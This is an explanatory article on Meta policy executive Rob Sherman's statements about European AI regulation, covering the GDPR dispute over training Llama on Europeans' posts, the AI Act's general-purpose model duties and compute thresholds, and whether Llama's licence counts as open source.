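# Rob Sherman on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

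## Who Rob Sherman is and what he said about Europe

Rob Sherman is vice president of policy and deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 23 July 2024 the Financial Times published an interview in which he warned, speaking about Europe, that Meta would find it harder to offer its most advanced artificial intelligence where regulators did not make their expectations clear. A European privacy regulator had recently asked Meta to stop training AI models on Europeans' data, and a separate EU law on AI was about to come into force. Whether his warning was sound depends on which rules were unclear, which products Meta held back from Europe, and why.

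### Career and present role

According to ITIF's *Rob Sherman*, a biography from a Washington technology think tank, Sherman took a degree in human-computer interaction at the University of Maryland and then a law degree at the University of Michigan, before advising technology and media companies at the law firm Covington & Burling. IAPP's *Rob Sherman*, a profile from the main professional association for privacy specialists, confirms that Facebook was one of his clients there. He joined Facebook in 2012.

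Stackforce's *Rob Sherman*, a recruitment site's copy of a profile he wrote himself, lists his later roles as manager for privacy and public policy from April 2012, deputy chief privacy officer from February 2014, and vice president from March 2019. In it he also credits himself with the policy framework under which Meta released Llama, its family of language models. A self-written profile is weak evidence of influence, but a former subordinate's account gives some support. Kevin Bankston, who joined Meta as AI policy director in 2019 after nearly two decades at civil liberties groups, told Bryant in *After Meta, Bankston furthers 'responsible AI development' with CDT* that Sherman had "a lot of authority that he's built up over the years inside Meta" and got him the resources to build a team that argued internally for responsible AI. Bankston had by then left Meta for an advocacy group,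 so he no longer had to please Sherman as his boss.

Sherman held the same post on 25 February 2026, when he gave evidence to a committee of the British Parliament, and his profile still listed it as current that spring. However, Meta's policy leadership is changing. In October, Allen (2026) reported in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* that Kaplan will leave in 2027. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, will take on external affairs, and C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, will gain policy responsibilities. Allen did not mention Sherman.

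### The two European laws

Sherman's job covers both privacy and AI. The EU regulates them through two different laws, which people often conflate when they argue about "European AI rules."

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs the use of personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, including a public Facebook post under someone's name. A company needs a legal basis to use this data, such as consent or "legitimate interests", which allows use without consent unless people's rights outweigh the company's interest. National regulators enforce the GDPR, and a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with its lead regulator, the one in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, this is the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). Regulators in other countries can object to its draft decisions, so the arrangement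 reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and Meta has faced a single GDPR penalty of more than one billion euros, as Fortune (2024) reported.

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to AI systems whether or not they involve personal data. Most of it sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. For chatbots, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and most other uses carry no new obligations. Sorting by use works badly for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, because they can do many different tasks and developers can build them into many products. The Act therefore has separate rules for the companies that provide these models, with extra safety duties for models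 that pose systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these rules.

Llama is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training and uses to compute its answers. Sherman explained the appeal of open weights to a House of Lords inquiry, as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) records. He said the first Llama needed very significant computing capacity, but after Meta released it, outside developers got it to run on a laptop. Sherman and Meta call Llama "open source", but a licence can let people download a model and still restrict what they do with it. The difference matters legally because the AI Act contains some exemptions for open-source AI, as The Decoder noted.

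### The July 2024 interview

Slashdot's *Meta Warns EU Regulatory Efforts Risk Bloc Missing Out on AI Advances* (2024), a post on a technology forum, quotes the central passage of the interview from the newspaper's report. Sherman confirmed that Meta had received a request to voluntarily pause training future AI models on data from the region. He said the purpose was to let the authorities there "get their arms around the issue of generative AI". Meta was complying, but he said such requests were opening a "gap in the technologies that are available in Europe" compared with other regions, and that with later, more advanced releases "it's likely that availability in Europe could be impacted".

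Sherman warned that if jurisdictions "can't regulate in a way that enables us to have clarity" about what they expect, it would be "harder for us to offer the most advanced technologies in those places". He called this "a realistic outcome that we're worried about".

These remarks contain a report of fact, a forecast and a claim about cause, and they deserve different degrees of trust.

The factual report is solid. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* likewise recounts that Meta agreed to stop training on EU data after a request from Ireland's data protection authority. (The excerpt on Slashdot has "the EU's privacy watchdog", but the EU has no single privacy regulator for companies.) Fortune attributed the halt to "pressure from privacy regulators", which is a little different from a voluntary pause, but both descriptions can be right. The Irish authority had made a request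 and not issued a ban, but a company does not lightly refuse a request from a regulator that can impose very large fines.

The pause therefore arose from Dublin's request under the GDPR. The AI Act could not have played a part, because it entered into force on 1 August 2024, nine days after the interview, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. In the quoted remarks, Sherman spoke of "jurisdictions" and of clarity in general, and did not blame the AI Act. The headline's phrase "EU regulatory efforts" could make readers think of the new AI law.

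His forecast is harder to assess, partly because he hedged it twice ("likely" and "could") and attached no product or date to it. Some gap already existed, since Meta had launched its AI assistant in the United States in 2023 while opposition from privacy regulators had put the planned EU launch on hold, according to The Irish Times' *European Union risks becoming the ‘museum of the world’* (2025). The larger difficulty is that Sherman was predicting his own company's conduct. If Meta later withheld a model from Europe, the forecast would come true whatever the reason, and a warning from the company that would carry it out is hard to distinguish from bargaining. Several Slashdot readers took it as a plain threat.

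The policy argument rests on the remaining claim, that a lack of clarity is what keeps technology out of Europe. There is independent support for the premise that the rules are unclear. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the GDPR does not make clear whether web scraping, the automated copying of web pages, is legal, and that national authorities such as the Dutch and the French had therefore reached slightly different conclusions. Meta and other companies made the same complaint in an open letter in September 2024, which described regulatory decisions as "fragmented and unpredictable".

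But Sherman's wording does not distinguish between unclear rules and strict rules, which are different obstacles. If every regulator in Europe had announced that a company may train on people's posts only with each person's prior consent, Meta would have had clear rules but far less data. If it would not have released its models in Europe on those terms, unclear rules were not its only obstacle. A fairer test of his claim is what Meta did in Europe once regulators had given it an answer, and whether it also held back products for which the rules were already clear.

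### What he said before and after

Sherman had spoken of European plans for AI with some approval at the House of Lords hearing on 14 November 2023, eight months before the interview. EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act at the time. Owen Larter of Microsoft had proposed that governments license the developers of the most capable models. Sherman disagreed, arguing that licensing would limit competition because only large companies could handle the overhead of upfront approval.

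Baroness Harding asked Sherman what an upfront regime without licences would look like, and he pointed to proposals in the EU. He said they would require a company to assess its own model before release, document the work, and meet further requirements if the model reached a certain threshold. The company would not have to ask a government for permission first. Harding compared this to the auditing of company accounts. Sherman said that was "exactly right" and that a regulator could "come behind" and check.

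The final AI Act treats the largest general-purpose models in broadly this way, with a threshold, assessments by the provider and a supervisor who can inspect them. The exchange shows that Sherman did not oppose upfront duties as such, though he was praising a design, and a company can like a design but object to the law legislators write from it. He was also already interested in predictable law. Asked about prospects for AI developers in Britain, he said that companies needed certainty on copyright so that they would not be "stuck in litigation".

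His other known comments came after the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply. At the Joint Committee on Human Rights' February 2026 hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether a global company ends up following the most onerous rules everywhere, and gave the AI Act as her example. Sherman answered mostly with examples from privacy law, according to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that Britain's version of the GDPR gives people a right to see the information a company holds about them, and that Meta had extended the tools for this to users worldwide. He also said that the EU GDPR has disclosure formalities that do not apply to British citizens, and that Meta saw no sense in extending these formalities to them.

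He said models are different because Meta does not build one for the UK, another for France and another for the US, so it needs "a consistent global approach" to building them. This may be the most useful thing he has said on the subject, because it suggests how a local rule could affect availability. Meta can adapt a disclosure notice or a settings page to each country at modest cost. But if one jurisdiction's rule affects how the model is trained, Meta has to change the model for everybody, make a regional version, or keep the model out of that place. Sherman did not draw this conclusion, and he did not repeat his 2024 warning or tell Chakrabarti whether Meta applies the AI Act's requirements outside Europe. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft, who sat on the same panel, was less worried about the burden on firms like hers. She said differing national rules were complicated, "but the reality is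 that we are big companies; we will figure it out".

Earlier in the hearing, Sherman praised Britain for leaving AI to its existing regulators, "in contrast to some other jurisdictions in the world". He may well have had the EU in mind, but he did not name it. When the chair asked which jurisdiction was getting human rights protection exactly right, he said he would not point to any single model.

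Sherman's record on Europe consists of only one newspaper interview about the EU and a few answers in London to committees concerned mainly with British policy. Most of Meta's statements on Europe have come from other people, whose arguments differ from his. The closest to Sherman's is that of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who with Daniel Ek of Spotify called in 2024 for "clearer policies and more consistent enforcement", as The Decoder reported. Nick Clegg, then Meta's outgoing president of global affairs, made a quite different argument at Davos in January 2025. According to Hersey (2025), he thought Europe was too far behind to compete with the US on foundation models and urged it to concentrate on using AI. Erin Egan, Meta's privacy chief, made the "museum of the world" remark to The Irish Times that May.

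Kaplan's objection also differs from Sherman's. In February 2025 he called the requirements in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models "unworkable and technically infeasible", as quoted by Nover in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*, and that July he announced that Meta would not sign the finished code. He was objecting to what the rules require, which a company can do only when it knows roughly what they require. Also in February 2025, Chris Yiu, a public policy director at Meta, blamed stringent regulation for the slow arrival in Europe of the AI features in Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. By April 2026 Meta was pressing the EU to undo existing rules. Markus Reinisch, its head of public policy for Europe, called efforts to simplify them "not yet ambitious enough" in a speech Meta published as *Can Europe Seize the AI Moment?* (2026).

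## The dispute over training on Europeans' posts, and the products Meta held back

Sherman gave his warning during a dispute over Facebook and Instagram posts. In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's DPC that it planned to train its language models on public posts and comments by adults in the EU. From 22 May it notified users of a new privacy policy, due to take effect on 26 June. The DPC seemed satisfied at first, telling Euronews (2024) that Meta had already delayed the launch after a number of its enquiries, "which have been addressed". About two weeks later Meta paused the plan.

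### noyb's complaints and Meta's answer

On 6 June noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. It asked them to use an urgency procedure, which lets a national regulator order a temporary halt without waiting for the lead regulator.

noyb (2024) argued that Meta needed opt-in consent but was claiming legitimate interests instead. The EU's Court of Justice had already refused to let Meta rely on that basis for personalised advertising. The precedent helps noyb less than it appears, because an advertising profile is about a particular user, while model training is not aimed at learning about any one person. noyb also criticised the opt-out form, which required users to log in and give personal reasons, and left some 400 million people to protect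 themselves. Anyone who missed the deadline seemed to have no way to remove their data afterwards.

Meta replied four days later. Fratta (2024) argued in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that models trained without Europeans' public posts would not accurately understand the region's languages, cultures or trending topics. He said Meta had sent more than two billion notifications and emails, each linking to an objection form that took three clicks to reach, and that it would honour every objection. He also said Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

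The point about rivals is a reasonable complaint about uneven treatment, but it is not a legal defence, since the rivals may have broken the law too. Pesch, a law professor and severe critic of Meta, grants part of the complaint in *AI hot mess*, writing that Meta gave users a degree of control "currently unmatched by its rivals" by announcing its plans and letting them object.

Parts of noyb's case weakened over time. It had read the new policy as covering nearly all the non-public data Meta had collected since 2007, but Fratta ruled out using private messages between friends and family or the accounts of minors. By 2025 users no longer had to give reasons for objecting. But noyb was right about removing data from trained models. Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, confirmed in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that an objection affects only future training,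 because nobody can yet remove the influence of particular data from a finished model.

The pause came on 14 June, after what the DPC (2024) called "intensive engagement" with Meta. According to an update to Fratta's post, the DPC had made its request on behalf of Europe's regulators. Meta also said there that it could not launch its AI assistant in Europe for now because, without local information, it could offer only "a second-rate experience".

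### The Board's opinion and the restart

On 4 September 2024 the DPC took the problem to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national regulators meet. It told the Board that the regulators had "no harmonised position" on AI training. This is probably the best evidence for Sherman's complaint about clarity, because it came from Meta's own lead regulator.

The Board answered on 17 December. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepted that legitimate interests can justify training if the company passes a test that regulators must apply case by case. It also warned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The GDPR can therefore still apply to a finished model, which creates a difficulty for a company that lets anyone download its models.

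Meta announced the restart on 14 April 2025. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) said the Board had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". That is a stretch, because the Board had set out general criteria and passed no judgment on Meta. The DPC then reviewed the revised plan, took comments from other regulators and made its own recommendations. According to the DPC (2025), Meta gave users longer notice and an easier form, updated its de-identification and output filters, and revised its risk assessments. The DPC did not declare the result lawful, and it required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

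The Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer group, applied for an injunction to stop the training. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the application on 22 May 2025 and dismissed it the next day. Meta started training on 27 May.

Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), a law firm's commentary that strongly favours the ruling, overstates the "much-needed legal certainty" it provides, because the ruling was an emergency decision based on a quick review of the evidence. Pesch, relying on the minutes and on two people who attended the hearing, reports that the judges said in court that the plan would clearly breach the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and then ruled the other way. The judges also indicated that they would probably have to follow the DPC, which had issued a one-page statement the night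 before. Her two informants, one involved on the consumer group's side and the other an independent observer, gave matching accounts.

Pesch's account of the Hamburg authority illustrates how unsettled the law still was. In July 2024 the authority had argued in a paper that language models do not contain personal data. At the Cologne hearing its representative abandoned that view and announced an urgency procedure to stop Meta in Germany. Five days later the authority dropped the procedure to allow a consistent European position.

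A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then sought an injunction from the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein. On 12 August 2025 the judges dismissed its application as not urgent enough, without deciding whether the training was lawful. The Verbraucherzentrale NRW told Computer Weekly it was considering whether to continue its own case. Gretchen Scott, a lawyer at Goodwin, told the magazine that the legal basis would remain uncertain until the EU's top court ruled.

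### The legitimate-interests test on one Instagram post

Suppose Anna, an adult with a public Instagram account, posts a photo of a friend captioned "Jonas Weber is home after his heart operation". Jonas has no account. May Meta train on the post without asking either of them?

**Interest.** The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. The Board gives developing a conversational assistant as an example, and the Cologne court accepted Meta's interest in building one. The interest is the same for every post, so the result here is the same for Anna and Jonas. Pesch objects that Llama is a general-purpose model with far more uses than an assistant, and that the judgment never mentions it. If she is right, the court approved a narrower purpose than the real one.

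Necessity means that using the data must serve the purpose and that no less intrusive method would serve it equally well. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta persuaded the court that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and found them less suitable. This argument concerns the whole dataset, since no model needs Anna's caption in particular. A stricter judge might ask whether Meta needs Jonas's name, since the model could learn the same German from his sentence with a false name in it. The Board suggests substituting fake names and mentions language models as a case where this may be suitable.

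Meta told the court that it de-identifies the data. But heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes that names and other identifiers go into the training set in an unstructured, "tokenised" form (broken into fragments), which does not make them anonymous, and that Meta does not obscure faces in photographs.

The Board tells regulators to weigh the company's interest against people's rights by considering how sensitive the data are, how their use could affect people, what people could reasonably expect, and what the company has done to limit the harm.

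The balance favours Meta in Anna's case. She chose to make the post public, Meta notified her, and she had six weeks before training began to object or make her posts private. The court held that users could expect Meta to train on anything they posted from 26 June 2024 onwards. That argument fails for the older posts Meta also uses, so the case for using a post from 2015 rests more heavily on the notice and the opt-out.

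Jonas is in a much worse position. He did not publish anything, and he has no account through which Meta could notify him. Even if he had an account and had objected, his objection would not cover Anna's post. The Hamburg authority advises asking the account holder to object or to delete the post, but Jonas can do that only if he knows the post exists. In Meta's favour, the court thought it unlikely that anyone would be identified from such a large, unstructured body of data.

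Jonas's operation raises a further difficulty, because the GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data, even when a company has a legitimate interest. An exception for information that people have manifestly made public about themselves would cover Anna's own operation but not Jonas's. The court drew an analogy with search engines and held that Meta is not targeting Jonas, so the prohibition applies only once he asks for the data to be removed. The judges were unsure enough to say they would refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

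They had reason to be unsure. The Board had left sensitive data out of its analysis, but it cited an earlier judgment against Meta. In that case, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, using any of the data is unlawful if even one sensitive item is not covered by an exception. On a literal reading, one caption like Anna's would make the whole set unlawful to use.

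### The proposed change to the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed a legislative package, the Digital Omnibus, to settle part of the dispute. The member states agreed their position on its data provisions on 21 October 2026. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), they want a new GDPR article stating that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Companies often rely on that basis already, but its use has been legally disputed.

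noyb called the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans in noyb's *AI* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that campaign groups see the new article as a blanket permission. That may overstate it. The article refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which includes the balancing step, so a company would presumably still have to weigh Jonas's rights against its own interest. But it would no longer have to fight over whether it needed consent in principle, which was the centre of noyb's complaint.

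None of this is law yet. Ströbele Romero found the groups in the European Parliament still far from agreement, and Cornelißen doesn't expect Parliament to adopt a position until February 2027, with negotiations with the member states to follow. In December 2026, two and a half years after the pause, Meta is therefore still training under the existing text.

### What Meta held back

Sherman said that later, more advanced releases could become less available in Europe. In mid-July 2024, days before his interview appeared, Meta had already told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

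| Product | Outside the EU | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant | US, September 2023; UK, October 2024 | March 2025, starting with the chat function |
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 models that handle images | September 2024 | Licence withheld from people and companies based in the EU |
| Llama 4 (multimodal) | April 2025 | Same exclusion in the licence |

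The gap was real, though narrower than "the most advanced technologies" might suggest. Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest text model to that point, on the day the interview came out, and Europeans could download it too. The assistant was also missing from Europe before the dispute began. By June 2024, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*, Meta had put the assistant into its apps in the US and 13 other countries, none of them in Europe.

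Meta's explanation for the assistant's delay does not fit the dates well. In June 2024 Meta said it could not launch the assistant without training on local information, but it launched it in the EU in March 2025, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts. The missing posts therefore did not make a launch impossible. Either the product was good enough without them, or Meta decided that a second-rate product was better than none. The pause in training may still have contributed to the delay, since a company under pressure from its privacy regulator has reason to be cautious about launching a related product.

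The Llama exclusions are harder still to attribute to the pause. The DPC's request concerned training on Europeans' posts, and did not stop Meta from releasing models trained on other data. OpenAI and Google were offering multimodal models in the EU at the time, under the same GDPR. The licences make an exception for end users, so a European could use a product built on Llama 4, but a European start-up could not get a licence to build one. Meta itself judged the risk too high. Its worry may have been legal, since the Board considers that a model can contain personal data, and any large collection of photographs includes many faces.

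Meta used the models it had held back to argue for a change of policy. In August 2024 Zuckerberg and Ek wrote that regulators had delayed Meta's training because they could not agree among themselves, even though Meta had broken no law. They said European organisations would miss the latest open-source technology as a result. In September Meta, Spotify, the telecoms company Ericsson and others published their open letter about inconsistent regulation. GZERO Media reported that the letter focused on open-source and multimodal models and warned that Europe "risks falling further behind in the AI era".

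The letter's complaint about inconsistency was fair, as the DPC's own request to the Board confirms, but the DPC made that request before the letter appeared, so regulators were already working on the problem. The letter's premise is also open to the objection noyb made in its complaints, that the law was clear enough and required consent, and that Meta disliked the answer. Pesch has the opposite worry from the signatories. She thinks courts and regulators under pressure not to obstruct AI have let Meta proceed before anyone understands the privacy risks.

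### Britain, with nearly the same law

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so it offers a rough comparison. Its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also asked Meta to pause. Stephen Almond said in the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024), published on the day of the European pause, that he was pleased Meta had "responded to our request to pause and review plans".

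In September 2024, three months after the pause, Meta announced that it would resume training on users' posts in Britain, with a simpler objection form and more time to object. It made the same announcement in the EU ten months after the pause, again with an improved form and longer notice. Meta's AI assistant reached British users five months before it reached the EU, and the Llama licences did not exclude British users.

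The wording of the law was nearly the same in Britain and the EU, so strict wording cannot explain the difference. Sherman's explanation, a lack of clarity, is only slightly more convincing, because Meta went ahead in Britain without the kind of assurance it wanted from the EU. The ICO said in September that it had not approved the training and that it was up to Meta to show that it complied.

Britain had a single regulator that was prepared to let Meta proceed at its own risk and watch what happened. The DPC had to persuade other national authorities, some of them openly doubtful, and any of them could have started an urgency procedure. This is a drawback of the European system, and it probably explains much of the delay in training. It doesn't explain why Meta excluded the EU from the Llama 4 licence in April 2025, nearly four months after the Board's opinion and a few weeks after launching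 the assistant there.

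## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the open-source exemption

The AI Act is the other European law that might have made Meta cautious, because Meta could plan for the Act's duties on general-purpose models before they took effect in August 2025. Meta complained most about the rules' effect on developers of open models, but the Act gives those developers a narrow exemption.

### The duties and who escapes them

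Article 53 of the Act gives the provider of any general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, in case the AI Office asks for it. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices that rights holders use to reserve their works. It must also publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

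Under Article 51, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have them, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

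The open-source exemption covers models whose licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute them, and whose developers publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It removes three duties for developers, but does not apply to systemic-risk models.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Systemic-risk model, any licence |
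|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

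The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the copyright policy and the summary are still required because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about its training data. The Commission issued the guidelines in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation of the Act they set out.

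Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, into compliance.

The exemption does fairly little for a company of Meta's size. Meta already has a European headquarters in Dublin, so it can easily find a representative, and it publishes long technical papers about its Llama models anyway. The burdensome duties are in the table's last row, and they apply even to models released under an open-source licence.

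### Llama 3.1 on both sides of the line

The Commission lets providers estimate training computation in any reasonable way, with an error margin of 30%. For a large "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every token (a word or fragment of a word), it offers a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training process corrects the model.

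Meta's Llama team gives the figures for its largest text model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The team reports the same total, which is nearly four times the threshold. The error margin therefore makes no difference, and the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. This means Meta must meet every duty in the table's last column, regardless of how open the licence is.

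The smaller models in the family are below the systemic-risk threshold. With roughly 15 trillion tokens, training takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for the 70-billion-parameter version and about 7.2 × 10^23 for the 8-billion version. Both figures are above 10^23, the level at which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose. Meta also used the largest model to improve the smaller ones. The Commission does not count the computation spent on training such a parent model, but it does count the computation spent on generating synthetic training data that the provider keeps private. Meta would have had to generate more than four trillion tokens with the 405B model to push the 70B one over the threshold, which is very unlikely at that stage of training.

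Whether Llama counts as open source has legal consequences for the 8B and 70B models, but not for the 405B model unless it is no longer classified as posing systemic risk.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. With the notification, it can argue that the model should be left out of the class because it is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, but it will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time. Meta would have struggled with that comparison in July 2024, when it described the 405B model in its own paper as on a par with GPT-4 and close to the state of the art, but would find it much easier in December 2026.

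A European start-up that adapts Llama is in a much easier position. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. For the 405B model, that is roughly 1.3 × 10^25 operations, twice what Meta used to train the 70B model. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small specialised dataset, uses far less.

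These figures also make the AI Act a poor explanation for Meta's decision to withhold some models from the EU. Meta released the 405B model there, the model subject to the heaviest duties under the Act, and two months later withheld much smaller models that could handle images.

### Meta's case for open models, and Sherman's letter about California

Meta had argued for a different structure. In a September 2023 position paper on the draft Act, it asked legislators to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, and to treat open models differently. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 2, took about a fiftieth of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B and would have been far below the threshold.

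It is reasonable to argue for regulating uses, because the developer of a language model cannot foresee every product that others will build with it, whereas a company that sells software for screening job applicants knows what its product does and whom it could harm. But that company did not choose the training data and cannot test for problems it has no way of knowing about, which is why the Act requires developers to give information to companies that build on their models. Some dangers also involve no such company. A person who uses a model to plan a cyberattack will not follow rules on how it may be used.

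Legislators rejected Meta's first request by adding rules for models to the Act's rules for uses, but they granted its second, the open-source exemption.

Sherman made his fullest argument about developers of open models in a five-page letter to Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, in June 2024, a month before his Financial Times interview. Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive and powerful models to test whether these could help someone attack infrastructure or make weapons capable of mass casualties. According to the Washington Examiner, Sherman criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing envisioned in the bill, and that industry and governments were still working out which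 ones to use.

He also argued that the bill would discourage the release of open models such as Llama, according to Local News Matters, a Californian news site. Meta reasoned that developers would keep their models closed if they feared being held responsible for everything other people did with them, and that start-ups would then lose the free models they rely on.

Wiener replied, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." He was right about who would have to comply, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million or needed more than a set amount of computing power to train. But start-ups that use Meta's models could be exempt and still suffer if the law led Meta to stop publishing them, which his reply does not address. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* recounts,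 so it is unknown whether Meta would have stopped.

The letter was about a Californian bill and is not evidence of Sherman's view of the AI Act. Seven months earlier, he had spoken favourably to the House of Lords about companies assessing their own models. The letter is compatible with that testimony, because a company can accept self-assessment in principle and still object to a legal duty to run tests that nobody has agreed on.

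The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that in Europe, too, outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may at first be inconsistent, and it plans to take this into account in enforcement. That is sensible, but the immaturity of testing also means that a company investing in compliance now can't be sure which tests will satisfy the AI Office.

### Why open weights may need more care before release

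Opponents point out that nobody can recall released weights. If a closed model turns out to help people make weapons, its developer can change it or switch it off the same day. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can keep running, altering and sharing their copies. The AI Act lets the Commission order a provider to recall a model, but for Llama such an order would mainly stop new downloads from Meta. People had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to Local News Matters.

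Meta argues that it is unfair to hold a developer responsible for uses of its model that it cannot see or stop. Meta's critics argue that this lack of control is a reason to require more thorough testing before release, because the developer cannot fix problems afterwards. Both can be right, since a legislature could limit the developer's liability for what others do with the model and still require serious testing.

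The Act partly does this by keeping Article 55 in force for open models above the threshold. But a few of the article's duties are poorly suited to open models. Protecting a model's weights against theft makes sense before release but very little afterwards. A provider must also reduce risks throughout a model's life, but it cannot update copies on other people's computers.

### Whether Llama is open source

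Under Llama's licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. All users must also follow a policy that forbids certain uses.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open source, objected in 2023 that the Llama 2 licence did not meet that definition, which bars licences from discriminating between users or purposes. *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), a letter to the Commission, took up the objection. It was signed by thirty-one members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. They wrote that Meta's AI is "only free and open until a business wants to compete with them", and asked the Commission to clarify that such systems do not count as open source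 under the Act.

The letter overstates its case in places. It describes the user clause as a burden on anyone who builds a highly successful product with Llama. The clause depends on a company's size on the day of release, so it affects a handful of existing giants but not a start-up that grows later. The letter also objects that Meta forbids using Llama to train other AI systems, but Meta had already relaxed that ban with Llama 3.1, whose licence allows such training if the new model's name begins with "Llama". The letter's central point still holds, because a licence that excludes Meta's largest competitors is not open to everybody.

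The parliamentarians also objected that companies withhold information about their training data. The law does not support this objection, because the exemption does not require developers to publish their data. The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, written by a member of its Brussels staff, describes lawmakers' repeated concern that if open source required fully publishable data, every model trained on a dataset could lose its open-source status because of one copyrighted image included by accident.

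Three months after the letter, the Commission largely gave the signatories what they wanted. Its guidelines disqualify a licence if any of the four rights (access, use, modification and distribution) is missing. The disqualifying terms include "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds", such as requiring an additional licence above a certain number of monthly users. The Commission doesn't name Llama, but Llama's is probably the best-known licence that fits the description. The Llama 4 licence also excludes the EU, which is a further problem because the Commission understands access as a right of "anyone interested".

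The Commission is more lenient than the OSI about forbidden uses. It accepts specific safety terms if they are proportionate to a significant risk and do not unfairly target particular users. Some of Meta's use policy might therefore pass, and Meta could probably bring the Llama 3.1 licence much closer to qualifying by deleting the user clause. As the licence stands, the 8B and 70B models do not qualify on the Commission's reading, and Meta must provide the documentation for them by August 2027. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question authoritatively.

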